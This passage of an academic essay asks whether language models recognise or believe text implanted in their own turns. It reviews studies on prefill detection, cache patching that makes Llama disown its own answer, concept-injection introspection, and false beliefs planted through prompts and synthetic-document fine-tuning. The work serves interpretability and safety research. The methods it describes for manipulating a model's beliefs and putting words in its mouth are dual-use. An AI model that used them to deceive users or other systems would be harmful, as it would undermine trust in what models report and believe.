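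The advantage of a model's own text was between 0.1 and 0.4 nats in models with about 70 billion weights, and almost zero in models with about two billion. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B showed a much larger contrast between web pages and its own chat replies. Its median entropy was 1.74 nats on the web pages, equivalent to choosing among five or six equally likely tokens, and 0.02 nats on its replies. But web pages also differ from chat replies in format and subject, so the comparison between chat models is better evidence that a model responds to its own writing.

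To see what surprise does, G. and Lindsey took a fixed context, added one token, and measured how the entropy changed. They tried tokens from the most likely to the very unlikely, and found a roughly linear relation:

ΔH / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β

The first term depends on how much more surprising the token was than expected. If the token was exactly as surprising as expected, this term is zero and only β remains. On web text, β was close to zero. In the chat format, it was strongly negative, so the model became steadily more certain unless surprising tokens interrupted this trend. The experimenters also found an internal pattern that tracks surprise. Pushing the model's activity along this pattern changed its entropy, so the pattern is a cause of the effect.

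It is less clear that the effect exists to detect authorship. G. and Lindsey compared versions of OLMo-3, a model whose developers publish its intermediate stages. After pretraining, the model reacted in the same way to its own text and other models' text. Supervised fine-tuning produced a difference within assistant turns. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies, extended the difference to other text, and reinforcement learning increased it. But in supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization, the model learns from replies that it does not generate during training. It therefore began to treat its own writing differently before it was trained on replies it generated as it learned.

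One explanation G. and Lindsey suggest is that training on assistant replies makes the model more confident in assistant turns, so it writes less surprising text there, and reading unsurprising text makes it more confident still. The model would then respond differently to its own text because that text is usually unsurprising to it, not because it recognizes who wrote it.

### Plans stored in the cache

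A chat model often settles on a topic before it writes anything. G. and Lindsey gave Llama open-ended prompts such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", covering eight domains from food to philosophers, and collected 50 replies to each. In every domain, the chat model's replies covered fewer topics than the pretrained version's, and its most common topic came up more often.

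They then tried prefills that did not fit the model's choice. When asked to describe haggis, the model begins "Haggis is". The experimenters put this opening at the start of a reply to the open-ended prompt about food. The chat model was less certain in the text that followed than when the same opening came after the request for haggis. The pretrained model was more certain, perhaps because the opening narrowed down what text was likely to follow.

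The model wrote those words in another conversation, so they are implanted text in this one. The higher entropy came from their poor fit with the prompt. A model's own words can therefore raise entropy, as another author's words would.

G. and Lindsey next instructed Llama to answer a question and then report whether someone had prefilled the start of its answer. In one version, the user asked the model to think of a food, and the model chose one itself, such as pizza. Normally it then correctly reported that nobody had prefilled its answer. The experimenters then replaced the key-value cache entries for the user's message with entries from the request to describe haggis, leaving the text of the conversation and the cache entries for the answer unchanged. The model now reported that its answer had been prefilled, although it had written the whole answer itself.

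The experimenters produced this error in all eight domains. They tried starting the replacement at several points in the text and counted a domain as a success if any starting point worked. Starting at the first word of the answer worked in five domains.

The experimenters could also make the model accept words it had not written. In five domains, the model reported short prefills with probabilities between 0.56 and 0.99. When the experimenters replaced the entries for the open-ended prompt with entries from the matching specific prompt, the probability fell below 0.01 in four domains and to 0.16 in the fifth, chemical elements. These results come from a single model and a few simple prompts, but the changes were large and went in both directions.

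The replacement worked even when the experimenters made it after the answer was complete, just as the model began to examine the answer. The model had therefore not marked the answer as its own or someone else's while producing it. It seems to compare the answer with the stored plan only when it has to give a verdict. This comparison also differs from the reaction to surprise. Applying only the part of the change that lay along the patterns for surprise and entropy did not alter the verdict, while applying the rest reproduced the whole effect.

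On the causal theory, a memory of writing something requires a trace left by the writing. The plan that Llama uses cannot be that trace, because it is in the cache entries for the user's message, which the model computes before its answer begins. If the model read the conversation again, it would compute the same plan, even if a developer had written the answer. The model is like a person who finds an unsigned note and decides whether they wrote it by checking whether it says what they would have said.

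### Detecting a disturbance without identifying it

Lindsey told models that a researcher might inject a "thought" into their activity and asked whether they detected one. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the injected concept in about 20 percent of trials. The ordinary Claude models made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection. Random patterns had to be stronger to have any effect, and even then the model noticed them in only 9 of 100 trials. Still, this shows that a model can correctly report an injection even when the injected pattern represents nothing.

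In that experiment the injection continued while the model answered, so the model might have been responding to a present disturbance. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept only while the model processed the first exchange of a conversation. They then stopped the injection and asked whether the model detected an injected thought in its previous message. Both the first exchange and the question were fixed text, the same with and without the injection, so only the cache could carry any sign of the injection.

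The main model was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The researchers measured the probability that it would answer "yes". When the model had only a basic explanation of the experiment, the injection raised this probability from 0.2 to 0.3 percent. When they added a document that described how information passes through the cache and summarized Lindsey's findings, the injection raised it from 0.8 to 39.9 percent.

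Pearson-Vogel and colleagues checked whether the injection just made the model more likely to say yes. The injection barely changed the answers to factual questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater, and random noise of the same strength had almost no effect on the answers about injection. But the injection shifted some answers to questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points. The result also depended heavily on the prompt and the model. The explanatory document helped the larger Qwen2.5-72B but made Llama-3.3-70B less accurate.

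Results with different prompts also suggest that the model does not know what kind of interference it is detecting. Some prompts wrongly said that the researchers had retrained the model's weights to favour a concept, and Qwen-32B did about as well with these as with prompts that described the interference correctly.

The model's activity did contain information about the concept. When the researchers asked it to pick the concept from a list of nine and examined a late layer, they could recover up to 1.66 of the 3.17 bits needed to identify it, roughly enough to narrow the nine possibilities down to three. They could almost always recover "programming" but never "cats" or "bread".

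Researchers dispute whether this counts as the model identifying the concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, reply that an injection can have lasting effects that the model does not recognize as effects of an injection. They tested 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in up to 53.9 percent of its coherent answers, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9 percent. Neither model reported an injection in its control trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama).

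The wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concepts. Qwen named a wrong concept 4,733 times, and 3,542 of those guesses were "apple". Wrong guesses also tended to come earlier in a reply than right ones. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before the reply began, Qwen reported injections about as often but mentioned the right concept much less often. They conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is, and that right answers come mainly from the injection continuing to push the model towards the word.

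In another test, they replaced the model's turn at the start of the conversation, normally "Ok.", with a concept such as "Bread." The word alone didn't lead either model to report an injected thought. When they also injected the concept, the word helped the models name it more than it helped them notice the injection. So an out-of-place word in the assistant's turn doesn't by itself produce every kind of report that something is wrong.

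Some "yes" answers in these experiments don't reflect a detected disturbance. At many layers, an injection made Qwen as likely to say that another model had received one as to say that it had itself. Lederman and Mahowald therefore rely on the layers where Qwen said this about another model less often, but even there it sometimes claimed to feel that it had hands.

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found a mechanism in Google's Gemma3-27B that could explain how a model detects an injected concept without being able to name it. Some internal features respond to many kinds of disturbance, and different concepts activate different ones. These features all suppress a shared set of later features that would otherwise make the model answer "no" when asked whether it detects an injection. Naming the concept depends largely on other mechanisms in later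 layers. OLMo first became able to tell injections from ordinary trials at the direct preference optimization stage of training.

A general alarm of this kind might not distinguish an injection from unusual text. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (*Can LLMs Introspect?*, 2026) tested this by telling a model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, without changing its activity directly. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often classified such prompts as injections. Even when given "manipulation through text" as an option, the models could not reliably tell these prompts from injections. Training might teach them to do so, but their success at noticing injections does not show that they recognize the source of a disturbance.

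The most recent follow-up shows that a disturbance can leave a detectable trace even in an untrained network. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (November 2026), Rubin, Timmel and colleagues showed OLMo 3 nine sentences, disturbed its processing of one, and asked it which one. They also trained a simple classifier to find the answer from the model's activity. Early in pretraining, the classifier was right 98.3 percent of the time, while the model's own answers were no better than chance. By the end, the model was right 89.6 percent of the time. In a network with random, untrained weights, the classifier was right 37.2 percent of the time, compared with 11.1 percent for guessing.

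Activity in the untrained network therefore carried information about the disturbance, though no training had given it the function of carrying that information. On the account that Coelho Mollo and Millière take from teleosemantics, the activity did not represent the disturbance. Likewise, a trace of implanted text in a model would not be enough to show that the model represents anyone as the text's author.

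### Detecting and resisting a foreign opinion

The most direct evidence about implanted text comes from ordinary conversations in which nobody interferes with the model's activity. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) began with 1,527 harmless questions about preferences, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters. They asked each question in seven wordings and, for each model, kept only the questions it always answered the same way. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, had 652 stable preferences.

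They then inserted text that favoured one of the two options. This text was the start of the model's reasoning, the start of its answer, or a complete earlier turn, after which the user asked for one final choice. They measured *detection* by asking the model afterwards whether all its previous words were its own. They measured *resistance* by checking whether its final choice differed from the one in the inserted text.

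Opus 4.5 detected 9 to 35 percent of insertions that opposed its preferences, depending on where they were placed. It never disowned genuine text under the standard question. False reports were also rare in the other models, although Gemini 3 Flash disowned 7.9 percent of its own replies in the reasoning condition. Four of the eight models almost never detected an insertion.

Detection and resistance often came apart. Across all models and conditions, the correlation between them was only 0.08. This figure is partly a result of the four models that detected almost nothing, but the two measures also diverged in Opus 4.5:

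| Inserted text | Detected but followed | Resisted but not detected |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| Complete earlier turn | 4% | 28% |

Detection and resistance respond to different kinds of mismatch. Wang and colleagues compared text that opposed the model's preference with text that agreed with it, and text the model had written for the study with versions rephrased by another model. For Opus 4.5, an opposing opinion multiplied the odds of resistance by about 32 but the odds of detection by less than 2. Rephrasing by another model multiplied the odds of detection by almost 5 and had little effect on resistance. Style affected detection in all three Claude models in the study but not in Gemini 3 Flash.

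Much of the resistance may therefore reflect only a stable preference. A model that always prefers indie games may choose them again whatever the transcript contains, without detecting anything odd about its earlier turn.

Detection also relied on clues that had little to do with authorship. When the researchers let Opus 4.5 explain its verdicts, 97 percent of its explanations for detected reasoning insertions mentioned unusual structure, chiefly a visible tag around the reasoning that it rarely produces for casual questions. For complete earlier turns, it cited style most often, and in half the cases it cited a contradiction with its later answer. In a separate test on longer transcripts, the evaluation software had added hidden tags to messages from OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Opus 4.5 cited the tags as evidence, and its verdicts depended on whether they were present.

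On a set of programming problems, GPT-5.2 and some Gemini models were also more likely to claim a transcript as their own if the attempt had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successful work, so testing it only on other models' transcripts would overstate its ability to recognize its own work. The same problem affects the finding that Opus 4.5 disowned 88 percent of transcripts in which the assistant had behaved badly, because the study had no genuine transcripts of that kind for comparison.

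The wording of the question greatly affected detection. Opus 4.5 detected 95 percent of insertions in its reasoning under the most favourable conditions. But when Wang and colleagues replaced a turn in a conversation and asked models to continue it, only Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever remarked on the change unprompted. A model can therefore have the information it needs to identify a sentence as inserted and still continue as if it had written the sentence itself.

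### Mismatch and authorship

All these verdicts depend on how well the text fits the model's plans, preferences and habits, or on superficial signs that usually accompany foreign text. In the example of the 412 rows, suppose again that the model gave each of the ten tokens in "I opened the file and counted 412 rows." a probability of 0.05. The surprise is then

10 × (−ln 0.05) ≈ 30 nats

If the model had by rare chance written the sentence itself, the surprise would still be 30 nats, its stored plan would be the same, and it would be just as likely to disown the sentence. In this duplicate case, disowning it would be a mistake, though it would be correct after the implantation.

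The models in these experiments are older than the leading models of December 2026, and newer ones may be much better at detecting implanted text. But no model can use the tokens alone to distinguish an implanted transcript from an identical one it wrote itself.

Functionalists can still treat most implanted text differently from most text a model writes, because the two usually don't produce duplicate internal states. If the model would normally have opened the file before reporting a count, the implanted sentence may leave it less certain, readier to check the figure, or more likely to deny that it counted anything. These are differences in the state's present role, so a functionalist could conclude that the model believes only weakly, or not at all, that it counted the rows. The same conclusion would apply to the duplicate.

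The patching experiment shows that a model's judgement about its past can change while the past stays the same. A historical theorist can accept this, because a theory on which origin fixes content doesn't require the thinker to be able to detect that origin. A state's origin need not be visible in the state, just as a burn need not show whether the sun caused it. Though it can mislead, a mismatch is still good evidence that someone else wrote a passage, because models rarely write text to which they assign very low probability.

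Teleosemantics leaves open whether the state behind the verdict represents that someone else wrote the text, or only that the text is not what the model would have written. The frog's visual state raised the same problem. Neander's theory favours the second reading, because a model's mechanisms can respond to a mismatch but not to authorship itself. On Millikan's theory, the content depends on what had to be true for the use of the state to succeed. According to Lindsey, Anthropic trains Claude to resist attempts to put words in its mouth through prefills. If that training rewarded Claude for disowning text when other people had written it, the state could be about authorship on Millikan's theory.

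The two readings differ on whether Llama's internal state was accurate when the model disowned its own answer about food. The state was false if it means that someone else wrote the answer, but accurate if it means only that the answer doesn't fit the plan now in the cache, because the experimenters had replaced that plan. In the second case, the model's only mistake was in the words it printed.

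## Whether a model believes implanted text or only continues it

A model may take an implanted sentence to be its own and still not believe it. It might continue from "I opened the file and counted 412 rows" the way a novelist continues from a character's last line. The state behind its answers could be a supposition, a record of what the transcript contains, or part of a performance. Functionalists distinguish these from belief by what each state does.

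### Tests on the row count

Stalnaker, quoted by Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, holds that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true. Suppose the user wants to load the data file into a program that accepts at most 400 rows. The file has 398 rows, but a model that believed it had 412 and wanted to help would split the file first.

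The same example gives a test for each part of the belief role:

| What belief requires | Test | What a believer would do |
|---|---|---|
| Use in inference | The user asks whether the file will fit | Answer no |
| Guidance of action | The user asks the model to load the file | Split it first |
| Consistency across contexts | The user asks again in French, or asks for code that reserves space for each row | Rely on 412 each time |
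| Resistance to challenge | The user asks "Are you sure?" and gives no reason | Keep the figure, or offer to check |
| Response to evidence | The model opens the file and finds 398 rows | Switch to 398 |

A supposition can pass several of these tests. Someone who supposes for the sake of argument that there are 412 rows will conclude that the file won't fit, and will say so in French. But they will drop the figure when asked what they really think. A model that only keeps a record of the transcript will report that the figure 412 appeared earlier, but will have no reason to split the file.

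The last two tests need to be used together, because a model that believes the figure should keep it when the user merely doubts it and drop it after seeing the file. A model that drops 412 at the first "Are you sure?" may never have believed it, or may have learned that its counts are often wrong. If a model still gives 412 after reading the file correctly, it is probably just repeating its earlier answer.

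### False claims supplied in a prompt

The most thorough experiments concern general facts, which researchers can put into a model in several ways. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make Llama 3.3 70B accept 24 false claims. These ranged from plausible claims, such as Indonesia having withdrawn its application to join the BRICS group of countries, to claims that contradict basic science, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

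They compared three methods. For prompting, they had a Claude model write 20 persuasive sets of instructions for each claim and used the most effective set. For direct editing, they changed particular weights so that the model linked a subject to a new fact. For *synthetic document fine-tuning*, they trained the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated the claim as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

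Slocum and colleagues tested whether a model used a claim by giving it tasks that depended on the claim without mentioning it. One false claim was that cakes normally bake at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). For this claim, they asked for smart oven code, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompted models and document-trained models both tended to rely on the false claims, while directly edited models mostly didn't.

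The two successful methods gave different results when the models were challenged. The researchers told the models to answer from common sense and first principles, or had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often gave the claim up, while document-trained models mostly kept it, except for some of the least plausible claims, and often tried to persuade the opposing model.

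This suggests that a prompt leaves a shallower state than training does. But a prompted model has also learned from a great deal of text that cakes bake at 350°F, so if it responds to evidence, it should drop 450°F after a good argument. An implanted claim about how many rows are in a user's file could hold up better than a false claim about cakes, because training gave the model no earlier belief about that file.

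Slocum and colleagues also told a model outright to pretend that a claim was true. The model did well on direct questions but poorly when they also told it to scrutinize its reasoning. Prompted models failed in much the same way, so many of them may have been supposing the claims rather than believing them.

In one variation using implanted text, the researchers put a long description of a world in which the claim was true into the model's instructions, then added 20 invented exchanges with a user. The assistant endorsed the false claim in eight of these exchanges and gave true answers about other things in the other 12. Models accepted the claims more with the exchanges than with the description alone, but less than document-trained models did, especially when the claims were least plausible. The exchanges might have worked by showing the model how to answer, though, and a model can follow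 examples without believing them.

### Signs of belief inside the model

An experimenter can find out what people believe by paying them for accurate forecasts. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe one such scheme. Someone announces a probability *x* that the file has more than 400 rows, and receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it does and 1 − x² dollars if it doesn't. If the person's real probability is *p*, the expected payment is

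p × [1 − (1 − x)²] + (1 − p) × (1 − x²)

The expected payment is highest when the stated probability x equals the person's actual degree of belief p, so honest reporting earns the most on average. Someone who is 70 percent sure expects 79 cents for saying so and 70 cents for claiming to be certain. But a model can't receive the money, and it is unclear whether it would care about being paid. A promised reward may change its answers only because its training text describes how people respond to rewards.

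Herrmann and Levinstein therefore recommend looking for a representation of truth in the model's activity. They set four standards for calling such a representation belief-like, each a matter of degree. A researcher might look for one by training a *probe*, a small program that takes in a model's activity and outputs "true" or "false".

- *Accuracy*: the probe should mostly be right about settled matters on which the model ought to have true beliefs. The false row count can't be part of this check, because the method has to prove itself on true beliefs before anyone uses it to find false ones.
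- *Coherence*: the probe should give the same output for "The file has 412 rows" and "There are 412 rows in the file", and the opposite output for "The file does not have 412 rows".
- *Uniformity*: the same way of reading the activity should work for files, cities and sums.
- *Use*: the model should draw on the representation in working out what to write. If a researcher changed it from "true" to "false", the model should stop splitting the file.

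High accuracy alone does not show that a probe tracks truth. Herrmann and Levinstein tested a published probe that was right more than 80 percent of the time on common facts. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent. A probe may be tracking one of the many other properties that coincide with truth in a typical set of test sentences, such as being what most Westerners believe.

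With implanted text, a probe might track what the conversation treats as true. This could explain an odd result in Slocum and colleagues. A standard probe usually classified the false claim as true and the real fact as false in prompted models, as it did in document-trained models, yet the prompted models often abandoned the same claims when challenged.

In a harder test on a smaller Llama model, they then trained a probe to separate implanted false claims from true ones and checked it on subjects it had not seen. The probe picked out most of the false claims and failed only on the more plausible ones that they had implanted with documents, including all those about events after the model's training data ended. Even where the probe succeeds, the model may not disbelieve the claim, because the probe could be responding to something peculiar to the invented documents.

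Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, used a different method on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. They placed a false fact between special tags at the start of the prompt and measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" came up in their *Jacobian lens*, which translates activity in the middle of the network into the words it would tend to make the model write.

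The original model would not assert most of these false facts as its own knowledge, so they had it process implanted answers that a retrained version had written. The answers asserted the facts confidently in the assistant's turn, but the original model's activity pointed towards words for falsity far more than when the prompt contained no false fact. This is the best evidence so far that a model can process an assertion in its own turn without believing it.

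The result seems to conflict with that of the standard probe, but the studies differed in model size, in how persuasive the prompt was and in how they read the model's activity. Neither study used a claim like the row count, where the model has no information that contradicts the figure.

Sutradhar and Roger also tried to create a model that would believe any fact placed between the tags. They trained Qwen on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by a prompt that stated its fact, and then tested the model on facts it had not seen. They counted an answer as showing belief only if it relied on the fact without naming the prompt as the source. On simple questions, the share of such answers rose from 9 percent in the original model to 65 percent after training on 100 facts and 86 percent after training on 10,000. In the retrained model, words for falsity appeared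 no more often when the fact in the tags was false than when it was true. When challenged repeatedly, the retrained model held on to the facts better than the original model but less well than models trained separately on each fact.

So whether a model believes what its prompt contains depends partly on how it was trained to treat prompts. But the measure is too strict in one respect, because people who say "According to the timetable, the train leaves at nine" usually believe that it does. Likewise, a model that says "I counted 412 rows earlier" is giving the grounds for its belief, if it has one. The retrained model also named its source more often for events after its training data ended, about which it had no other information, and doing so would be sensible for a row count too.

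For statements about the model's own situation, Sutradhar and Roger measured only whether its behaviour changed, so they do not claim that it believed them. "I opened the file" is such a statement, so their results do not show whether a model would believe it.

### Opinions that change during a conversation

Text can also change a model's position gradually. Geng, Chen and colleagues asked models for an opinion, gave them a long task, and asked again (*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, 2025). In some tasks the model debated another model for ten rounds, or another model tried to persuade it. In others it read political books and documents of up to 80,000 words, or did research online. The researchers measured actions as well as opinions, for instance by letting the model choose among tools whose use implied a position.

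| Model and task | Stated opinion changed | Action changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, persuasion | 72.7% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5, debate | 54.7% | 40.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, debate | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4, reading | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading | 13.0% | 25.6% |
| GPT-5, online research | 1.7% | 9.9% |

These models date from 2025, and newer ones may be steadier. The gaps between words and actions matter more than the size of the changes. If a model now says it favours gun control but acts as before, Stalnaker's definition gives little reason to think it has a new belief. Similar percentages wouldn't prove that words and actions agreed, since the words could have changed on some questions and the actions on others.

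Stated opinions changed within the first few rounds of persuasion, while actions kept changing as the conversation grew longer. Implanted text might work the same way. A model could start repeating the figure 412 at once but act on it only after it had been treated as true for several turns.

Geng and colleagues also tried to find which passages caused the changes after reading. They masked up to 200 of the sentences most relevant to each question, but the changes did not consistently shrink. The models seem to have responded more to a text's general slant than to its arguments. This counts against belief on the test of response to evidence, and it is roughly what one would expect if the models had begun to speak in the text's voice.

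### Who would hold the belief

An actor who says "I counted the rows" doesn't believe it, although the character may. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan applies this idea to chat assistants in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024). Shanahan is wary of saying that simple assistants have beliefs, because they cannot "participate fully in the human language game of truth". Describing them as playing the role of someone with beliefs still helps people explain and predict what they write, without assuming that they literally have beliefs. Shanahan expects talk of an assistant's beliefs to become increasingly appropriate.

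Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, goes further and treats conversation with a chatbot as make-believe, where the chatbot's words have meaning only within the fiction. This raises the question of how make-believe can help a user who has a real file to load. Mallory connects the account with how people learn from scientific instruments, which suggests an answer. People can rely on a thermometer without thinking it believes anything about the temperature.

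On either view, the model's later answer of "412" may be true to the character without the network believing anything about the file. Even the character may not believe the figure. Shanahan describes a model as playing a whole distribution of characters at once, and more than one of them could have said "I opened the file and counted 412 rows". It might be a careful assistant who had counted, or a bluffer who hadn't. Suppose the model at first gives these a weight of 0.9 and 0.1. The transcript shows no sign that anyone opened the file, which happens in, say, 5 percent of conversations with the careful assistant and 90 percent of those with the bluffer. Then

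P(bluffer | no sign) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.67

Both characters would say "412" if the user asked how many rows there were, but the bluffer wouldn't rely on that number if anything important were at stake. The model would most likely be playing someone who didn't believe what they had said.

The role-play view has trouble explaining an assistant that acts as well as talks. If the model splits the user's file, the file is actually in two pieces. A functionalist can say that a system is a believer if it plays one this thoroughly, using real tools and getting real results. Shanahan's caution about simple assistants is compatible with that reply.

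Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether a model's dispositions to act are stable enough for belief. They find software agents suggestive, because an agent that breaks a task into steps, runs tests and revises its plan seems to have beliefs about the state of the code. But its goals come from the user's request, it may remember nothing between sessions, and its training may have left it with a patchwork of habits instead of a unified set of desires. They think instability is the most serious threat to the case for beliefs and desires, because a small change in wording can greatly change what a model does. They conclude that the evidence doesn't settle whether models have either.

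One reply they consider is that each session produces a separate agent with its own beliefs and goals. The agent in the conversation about the file could then believe the file has 412 rows, while agents in other conversations have no beliefs about it. Another reply is that a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the variation. A model might then repeat the figure 412 because users dislike contradictions, whatever it believes about the file.

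Whether we attribute the belief to the network or the session also affects whether it could respond to evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss the philosopher Grace Helton's argument that beliefs must be able to change in response to strong contrary evidence. A network's weights don't normally change during a conversation, so whatever they store may fail this requirement. But the activity that the context produces does change when new text arrives. The state that represents 412 rows exists only in that activity, and could change as soon as the model opened the file.

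The network is also a poor candidate because the same weights can serve thousands of conversations at once. If one developer implants the figure 412 and another, with the same file, implants 405, the network would have to believe both. A particular computer is a poor candidate too, because a service may use different ones for successive replies. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports an example from the philosopher David Chalmers in which machines in New York, Texas and California each produce one reply in a single conversation.

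Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that a user talks to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. He uses the term *quasi-belief* to leave open whether a system has real beliefs. A system quasi-believes something if it behaves in a way that can sensibly be interpreted as believing it. A model that passed the tests on the row count would quasi-believe that the file had 412 rows, whoever wrote the sentence. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that this approach concentrates on the mechanics and leaves out experience. The objection is reasonable as a point about what it is to meet another mind, but functionalists don't think a state needs experience to play the role of belief.

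When a conversation passes from one model to another, Chalmers counts the successive models as parts of one *thread*, because each takes over the context of the last. *Where is the Mind?* argues instead that each model running in the conversation is a separate individual. Suppose the first model really counted the rows and the second inherits the transcript. If the thread is the individual, it counted the rows itself and may remember doing so. If the second model is a new individual, it can have at most a quasi-memory of the count, and every assistant turn before its own is implanted text. On either view, the individual could believe the figure.

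### Partly filled roles

Functionalists don't have to answer yes or no in every case when asked whether a model believes something. One of the document-trained models in Slocum and colleagues' study used the false inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Similarly, a person may say that an old ladder is safe but refuse to climb it. In such cases, saying which parts of the role of a belief the state fills is more informative than insisting on a single answer.

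The inserted row count could likewise fill more or less of the role in different conversations. If the state passes all five tests, a functionalist should call it a belief, provided the model has some sort of goals for the belief to serve. If it passes only some, the model may have a weak belief or none.

A model may also believe one half of the sentence, that the file had 412 rows, without believing the other, that it had counted them. This would be so if it relied on 412 in everything it did but, when the user asked how it got the number, said it saw no sign of having opened the file.
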